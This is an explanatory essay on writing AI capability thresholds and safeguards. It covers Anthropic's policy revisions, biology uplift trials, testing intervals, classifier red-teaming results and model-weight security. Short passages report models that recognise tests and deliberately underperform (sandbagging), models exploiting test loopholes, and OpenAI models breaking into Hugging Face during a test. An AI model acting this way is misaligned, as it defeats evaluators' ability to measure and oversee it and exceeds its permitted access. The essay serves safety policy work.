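The clearest gap is in cyber capabilities. Anthropic never had a formal cyber threshold, but its earlier policy listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed this reference, along with those to radiological and nuclear risks, without giving a reason. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's 2024 figures give that view some support. He cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack, far below the trillions lost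 in the COVID-19 pandemic, and he considered the case for his cyber thresholds weaker than the case for some of his others. He still included two, and OpenAI's framework also sets cyber thresholds.

Early frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind used vague phrases that left a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert to cause severe harm, compared with other means. Both companies have since issued new versions, so this wording is not a guide to what they promise now.

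A threshold that measures a model's help "compared with other means" can fail if those means include AI models that are already available, because each new model is then judged only by its improvement on earlier ones. Ten small improvements could together make a novice dangerous without any one model crossing the threshold. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by fixing the comparison to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it gives no such date for basic weapons. A drafter who uses "significant help" or a similar phrase should state the starting point and keep it fixed.

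### When exact wording misses the danger

These examples suggest that a good threshold is precise, but precision has drawbacks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were divided on whether to set red lines for it. In the study, a red line was any limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is close to a capability threshold.

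Even supporters of red lines saw that they were hard to write. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. "Autonomous self-improvement", for example, describes what people fear but is hard to measure. A score on a test of research skill is easy to measure, but one model might reach it by being good at tests, while another might speed up research in ways the test doesn't cover.

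The interviewees also worried that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. One researcher at an AI company thought that AI might automate AI research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed lines. Their suggestions included requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, so that governments could decide what to do as events unfolded.

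However, reports alone don't commit anyone to act, which is the reason for having a threshold. A former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but everyone can see whether a company has followed it.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people who were not chosen at random, so the numbers for and against are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The problem the participants described is easier to assess, because Anthropic encountered it a few months later.

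### How Anthropic redefined its AI-research threshold

From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher one required a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. It added that ruling out this level of capability was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

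Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with one. A model would now reach the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had previously defined the higher threshold this way. In effect, the company had removed the lower threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

There is a good argument for the change. People fear that AI will start to improve faster than they can respond, and the new threshold is closer to that danger than the old one, which used a junior researcher's job as a stand-in. A model could do the whole job and barely affect the pace of progress if progress depended mainly on computing power or the judgement of senior staff. Another model might make every employee much faster without being able to replace any of them.

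But the higher threshold also comes later, since a model could probably do an entry-level job well before AI doubled the pace of the whole field. Anthropic had promised that at the lower threshold it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and it dropped that promise along with the threshold. A company has an interest in dropping a trigger that its models are about to reach, so outsiders had reason to be suspicious even if the argument for the change was sound.

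The new wording was also ambiguous. Some readers took "two years in one" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained in April 2026 that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two normal years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a year at double the rate would have to bring about the same. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the effort doesn't always bring twice the progress.

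By July 2026 the test had several more conditions. The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Each condition prevents a false alarm, but each also gives the company another reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic can only estimate the expected rate, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI's help.

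In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), traces the announcement to a share prospectus the company filed on 10 November. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of the company's research.

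Outside evaluators had already found the question hard to settle. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly improvement of about 76 times, compared with 81 at a factor of two, and that difference is too small to justify delaying a necessary safeguard.

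Anthropic could act when it did because the threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic would have had to wait for evidence from finished models, and by then the research that produced them would have been over. The drawback of the looser wording is that outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

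A drafter can reduce this conflict by using more than one trigger. The main threshold can describe the danger in broad terms and include a duty to act on expectations. Narrower triggers that are easier to check can come earlier and require smaller steps, such as a published risk assessment or tighter security. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, which Anthropic dropped as a threshold in February, would be a reasonable early trigger.

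## Testing whether a model has reached the threshold

A threshold such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon describes what would happen if certain people used the model for months, so testers have to rely on quicker and safer evidence. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky lists four ways to test for such an ability, from an experiment that would settle the question to the quick tests that companies mostly use.

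### The ideal experiment and its nearest substitute

In the ideal experiment, testers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise, and ask them to make and release a particular weapon. All of them would have basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine, but no human expert to consult. Some would also have the model. The model would have reached the threshold if the people with it succeeded reasonably often and did better than the others, and not otherwise. Nobody can responsibly run this experiment, but testers can use it as a standard for judging the tests they can run.

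The closest substitute for having people try to make a weapon is a laboratory trial that uses something harmless in place of the dangerous agent. Two groups, one with the model and one without, attempt work about as hard as the difficult parts of making the weapon. If the group with the model does much better, that is strong evidence of danger, because the model has helped real people do physical work. If both groups do equally badly, the result is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to detect a difference and the participants who had the model used it well.

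*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

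Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The virus was a safer stand-in that can't reproduce on its own. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

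| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row was the main measure, and it compares four successes in one group with five in the other. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting one that tripled them. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible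 range from 0.74 to 2.6. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but the models could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

An earlier laboratory study by Anthropic had the opposite problem. It found no sign that AI helped, but participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, according to a passage quoted in AI for Less Suffering's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*. A model's effect is hard to detect if nearly everyone succeeds without it, since it can't add much, or if nearly everyone fails. Testers therefore need to know roughly how well novices do without AI before they can design a good trial, and Active Site's results provide a baseline.

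The 5 percent success rate is below Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold, but it does not show that the models were safe, because the test differed from his scenario. Participants had eight weeks, while his hypothetical attacker has six months. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The shorter time would tend to lower the success rate and the other differences would tend to raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

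Before seeing the trial's results, specialists and experienced forecasters expected success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk converged, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. A company that has set a limit on risk needs an estimate of this kind, because a laboratory result doesn't by itself show how many attacks to expect.

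### Cheaper tests

Testers can also run a trial in which a human expert stands in for a future AI. Karnofsky suggests comparing novices who can message a specialist with novices who can't. This provides no direct evidence about any existing model. But if novices fail even with a specialist's help, lack of advice may not be the main obstacle, and the company may have chosen the wrong threshold. If they succeed, the transcripts show which questions mattered most, and testers can then put those questions to a model, for example by asking it to work out from a photograph what has gone wrong with an experiment.

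Having people plan the work without doing it is quicker. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial of this kind by Anthropic, which gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed no such trial for the other six.

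A large improvement in such a trial shows that the model can help with planning, but a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. A small improvement suggests that the model adds little to planning, although with groups this size a few unusually able participants could change the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a related design, in which novices use a model to answer biology questions and complete tasks on a computer. This design can show whether novices get useful answers from a model, but not whether they can do the physical work.

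The cheapest tests question the model on its own. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology problems, some with images. Testers can run a question set on every new model within days, and an outside evaluator can repeat the test.

### Why easy tests can only rule danger out

Testers deliberately make question sets easier than the dangerous task, so failing one is good evidence that a model is safe. If the model passes, this mainly means that the testers need a harder test. The model might also have passed by memorising answers that appeared in its training data.

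For several years this was enough, because models did worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article for METR (2026) by a co-author of the Active Site trial. Human experts score 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which assesses the dangers from its models, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 48.3 percent. All the models it lists beat the experts, so Anthropic now reports the test only to show a trend.

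The Active Site trial is the best evidence that a high score on a question set proves little about how well a model can help a novice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology question sets, but those models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but novices often couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos convey the look and feel of laboratory work better than text does.

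### Getting a model to show its full ability

A model can also fail a test that it is capable of passing. It may do better with a different prompt, some extra training or access to more tools. A malicious user could make these improvements, so testers have to try them first. Karnofsky argues that this takes people experienced in getting strong performance out of models, and enough time for them to work. Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion, and someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards.

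The result of a trial with human participants also depends on how well they can use the model. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have got further. Developers can also spend months after a model's release building tools that make it more useful than it was when tested. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

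It is harder to correct for a model that recognises it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The problem is especially serious for easy tests, because only a fail is informative, and a model that holds back, which testers call sandbagging, will fail even if it has the capability.

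Anthropic's risk report describes one possible sign that a model is underperforming on purpose. If the model's scores on potentially dangerous tasks peaked early in its final stages of training and then slowly declined, with no innocent explanation, the company would probably investigate. This check can catch a model that starts to hold back during training, but it would be less useful against one that had held back consistently from the start.

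### How often to test

Even a good test measures only what a model can do on the day of the test. A company that tests once a year could find no danger in January and have a dangerous model by June. The safety buffer prevents this only if the company tests often enough to find a model that has entered the buffer but is not yet dangerous.

To work out how much time a buffer provides, suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and that the company acts once a model comes within a factor *k* of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the trigger on one test. After *t* months its successors will be 2^(t/d) times as capable, and the next test has to take place before that growth reaches *k*:

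2^(t/d) < k, so t < d × log₂(k)

A fourfold buffer gives the company two doubling times, so if capability doubles every seven months, tests must be less than 14 months apart. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time on METR's mostly software-based tasks at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the limit would fall to 7.2 months, and increasing the buffer from fourfold to eightfold would add only one more doubling time, or 3.6 months.

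The interval also has to cover the time needed to run the test and put the safeguards in place. If testing takes one month and the safeguards take three, a company with a limit of 7.2 months has to start a new round of tests less than 3.2 months after the last. The Active Site trial took almost eight months from its first session to the publication of its results, which is longer than the 7.2-month limit.

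METR's figure concerns a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that the human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A time horizon is therefore only an indirect measure of dangerous ability. Models' ability to help with biological weapons may improve faster or more slowly than their time horizons, and a score on a question set can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100 percent. The calculation is most useful as a warning about how quickly test results go out of date.

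In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record, but about 131 days for models since 2023. A company that had set its testing schedule by the long-run average would already have been testing too seldom.

How capable a model is now is less certain than how fast models are improving. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the uncertainty in the human times was treated. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model were 2.3 times as capable as measured, a fourfold buffer would shrink to about 1.7 (4 ÷ 2.3). At a 3.6-month doubling time, the company would have to test again within 2.9 months.

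The METR article, by the trial's co-author, proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quick tests in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million to create LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its filters, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

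### Acting without a firm finding

Anthropic's most important unclear result came with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the planning trial, participants with the model scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points, which was 2.53 times the control group's 25 percent. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times, which would have required a score of 70 percent. The result was 7 points below that, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

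The other evidence was just as hard to interpret. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing whether the model could help with known biological weapons. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring one, but made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical mistake.

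Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. It kept the weaker safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. In the planning trial, people using Sonnet 4 had scored 42 percent, 1.7 times the control group's score.

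Anthropic then turned this decision into a rule. It now requires ASL-3 safeguards for any model that automated tests show to have general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It runs the expensive planning trials only on weaker models, to decide whether they can do without the stricter safeguards. This is a sensible use of a slow test, because a delay only means that a weaker model has more protection than it needs while the trial is finished.

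OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, on similar grounds. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had been warning since the spring that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, as TraeAI's *Dual-Use Risk* recounts. It defined "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as if it could and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

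Both companies' models were in what Anthropic later called the "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could no longer rule out danger but the models were not proven dangerous. Anthropic did not name the inconclusive laboratory trial it had supported, but it was probably Active Site's. Active Site received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and published its results six days before Anthropic's statement. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial ran. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6, which none of the participants had used.

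Better laboratory trials would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Anthropic's risk report points out that nobody knows how skilled real attackers would be, and that experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters. The tests also have to use substitutes for the dangerous work. A larger trial would measure the effect on the substitute task more precisely, but it would not resolve any of these three problems.

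The same problem has since arisen at the next threshold, which concerns help for people who already have expertise. According to WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and new research has no established procedure to mark it against. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed for a new weapon may have rested on fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

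### The incentive not to declare a crossing

When the evidence is unclear, most frameworks leave the company that built the model to decide what it means. This gives the company the incentive that Williams and Freund describe, to avoid declaring that the model has crossed the threshold, which would trigger costly safeguards. The incentive can matter even if the company falsifies nothing, because its staff can ask for one more test or give more weight to the reassuring results, and each of these choices may be reasonable in itself.

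The incentive is weaker when the safeguards are easy to put in place or nearly ready. Anthropic had already developed its ASL-3 protections when tests of Opus 4 gave the unclear result. Nine months later, Anthropic treated an unclear result differently when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability. Anthropic could rule the capability out only if the score was below 0.6, so this test no longer ruled it out. The company also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, given better tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said it couldn't manage week-long tasks with unclear goals and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic concluded that the model had not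 reached the threshold.

That conclusion may well have been right. The model had barely passed a line that the test's designer had set by judgement, and passing a rule-out test never proves that a model has the capability. The staff also gave specific reasons. But in the biology case, Anthropic had applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out, while here it ruled the danger out using its own employees' opinions. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the risk report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

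Surveys can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. During an 11-week investigation at Anthropic later in the year, METR found that staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet test scores suggested that the company's models had improved only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or much of the extra work may not speed up progress. In either case, employees' impressions are poor evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold based on the pace of research.

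The 1.9 figure had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could have more than doubled or fallen well short of doubling. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own assessment in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The share prospectus that led Anthropic to announce it had met the threshold followed five days later.

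An outside measurement probably made it harder for Anthropic to put off the decision. The decision also had fewer consequences than before, because version 3.0 of the policy had dropped the promise to pause. For the new AI-research threshold, that version committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap. We can't tell from one case how much the measurement and the policy change each contributed. But the policy change shows a trade-off for drafters. A company will find it easier to admit that it has crossed a threshold if little follows from the admission, but the threshold then provides less protection.

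Drafters can reduce the conflict without weakening the safeguards. The trial's co-author advises companies to start building safeguards well before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results should trigger them. A company that has its safeguards ready loses less by admitting that it needs them. Drafters can also set a maximum score for each rule-out test and state what happens when a model exceeds it. If the company wants to overrule that result with further evidence, the commitment can specify what kind is required, set a deadline for producing it, and keep the safeguards in force in the meantime.

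## Specifying the safeguards

The "then" part of the commitment applies when a model reaches the threshold or the company can't rule out that it has. The safeguards then have to prevent attackers from using the dangerous capability through the company's service and from stealing the model.

### Why one kind of safeguard is not enough

Deployment safeguards protect the service. The most basic is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists it among the ASL-2 measures, one level below ASL-3. Users can often get past refusal training with a jailbreak, so companies add other layers. Classifiers screen the conversation as it happens and can cut off an answer partway through. Access limits let a company relax these controls for users it has vetted, such as a laboratory with a legitimate need. Offline monitoring reviews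 conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer, but it can use slower and more accurate models than a live filter, and it helps the company find attacks that got through.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that deployment safeguards don't help if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Security alone isn't enough either, because a terrorist has no need to steal a model that gives weapons advice to any subscriber who asks.

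A model may also take harmful actions itself, even during training, before it has any users. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that after the break-in the company began training its frontier models without live internet access. It now relies mainly on isolated computing environments and monitoring until it has better evidence of how a model behaves. A commitment that covers this danger has to require safeguards from the start of training.

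### Measures, outcomes and safety cases

The simplest way to write the requirement is to list measures. Anthropic published such a list in 2024, while preparing for ASL-3. It planned to let only approved software run on staff computers, to require a colleague's approval for access to the weights, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. An auditor could check each item, but Anthropic described the list as non-binding. A binding list would go out of date as attackers changed their methods. A company could also complete every item and still be insecure, because one weak link can dramatically worsen overall security, as Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment primer.

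A requirement can instead state an outcome. In Karnofsky's example, a determined person must "reliably fail" to get weapons advice from the model. This leaves the company free to adopt better methods, and drafters can write the requirement before those methods exist. Anthropic made its ASL-3 commitment before it knew how to build safeguards that would meet it. At the time, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject.

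It is difficult to decide whether the company has achieved the outcome. ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability, but it doesn't specify how long testers should try, what access they should have or what counts as a pass. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets "robust" to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and rejects stricter readings that would cover unlikely paths or demand complete effectiveness. This interpretation is sensible, since no filter is perfect, and the company explained it openly. But the company chose it in the same document in which it concluded that it had met the standard.

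Drafters can specify how strong the safeguards must be by describing the attacker and the test in advance. They might require, for example, that ten skilled testers with 100 hours each get usable answers to no more than half of a secret set of questions. People may dispute the numbers, but they can do so before a product launch depends on the result.

The remaining option, and the most flexible, is to require a safety case. The company can use any safeguards it likes if it can show that together they make a particular model safe enough for a particular use. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that frameworks should commit companies to produce safety cases at set milestones and to adjust their safeguards according to how much confidence each case supports.

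OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

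Readers can criticise a safety case more easily than a bare claim of success because they can examine each step. Anthropic's safeguards report is close to a safety case. It argues that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because they would be hard to find and the company would fix them quickly.

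Over a six-month weapons project, that upper limit would still allow between 18 and 36 days of access. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on other steps in the argument, especially the claims that attackers need sustained help and that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection if attackers needed only a short period of help. An outsider can see exactly which assumption to test, but competent reviewers may still reach different judgments about whether the whole argument succeeds.

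These forms work well together. A commitment can make the outcome binding, list a few measures as a minimum, and require the company to explain in a safety case why it believes it has achieved the outcome.

### What ASL-3 contains

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the best-documented set of safeguards a company has put in place under an if-then commitment. For deployment, the company has to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence and test these by attacking them. It also has to fix breaches promptly and specify in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards are working. The remaining criteria cover trusted users and models that run on other companies' systems.

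When Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it deliberately limited the new classifiers to biological weapons. It designed them to prevent long, detailed guidance, not to hide individual facts that anyone can look up.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The company had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security roles, and reported 5.2 percent. That share is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether those employees could prevent the weights from being stolen.

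The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and an intruder can send out 10 megabytes a second without setting off an alarm. Copying them out would take about 2.3 days. Cutting the limit to 1 megabyte a second would stretch this to about 23 days, giving the security team more time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

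These controls are meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. The standard excludes about ten groups with resources comparable to a state's, as well as states that specifically target Anthropic. Since a revision in May 2025, it has also excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the model, although the two-person rule still makes theft harder for them.

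Anthropic left out the most capable attackers because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm. That is a good reason not to worry about a state using the model itself, but it doesn't cover a state or an employee stealing the weights and passing them on. Anthropic considered that unlikely.

### What it cost and how it performed

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than about the rest of ASL-3. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports how much extra computing the newer system requires.

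| | Original, January 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Effect on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Attack testing by people | more than 3,000 hours | more than 1,700 hours |

At these rates, a service handling a million requests a day would have refused about 3,800 more of them with the original system and about 500 more with its successor. A company can keep its promise much more easily when the safeguards use 1 percent of its computing budget than when they use nearly a quarter.

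But the figures for the original design come from two different systems. In the human tests, 405 people were invited to try to get a model to answer ten dangerous questions, and nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. They attacked a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues measured practicality on a later version, which they tested with automated attacks. It refused more than 95 percent of these attacks, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. So neither system was shown to be both practical and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attack.

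In a later public challenge, participants tried to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people succeeded on the first question, but only four succeeded on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. The classifiers had made misuse slow and difficult, but 50 hours is not much for someone who has six months.

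Anthropic therefore also relies on finding and fixing jailbreaks. It pays people up to $26,000 for reporting them, or $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. In one test, it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building and checking the new classifier took less than three hours, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more of the harmless questions on an advanced biology test, 21.5 percent compared with 17.9 percent before.

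None of these tests measured exactly what customers would use. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed in 2025 might be less robust than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms. In automated tests, the release version blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attack prompts based on 25 harmful biology questions. It blocked only 72.3 percent of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic didn't expect it to block everything, because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information. A commitment to block a certain percentage of requests therefore has to specify which requests the percentage applies to.

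Cunningham and colleagues later compared several designs by counting serious vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and seven in 795,000 against two newer ones. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 15 in the newer ones. The improvement is probably real, though the test questions and rewards varied. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for one of the newer designs, with substantial effort. No tester found an attack that made the final system, which used the least computing power, answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

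Outsiders have much less evidence for judging security. Anthropic described its controls, its certifications and its use of hired attackers, but it gave no success rates comparable to those for the classifiers. It also said it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Publishing more could help thieves, so someone with confidential access may have to check this half of the promise.

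Monitoring an AI agent's actions can cost more than screening for one kind of weapon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring raised computing costs by about 20 percent.

### RAND's five security levels

"Strong security" means little unless a commitment says whom it should keep out. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues provided a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND. They considered 38 ways of attacking a company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five levels by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

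| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

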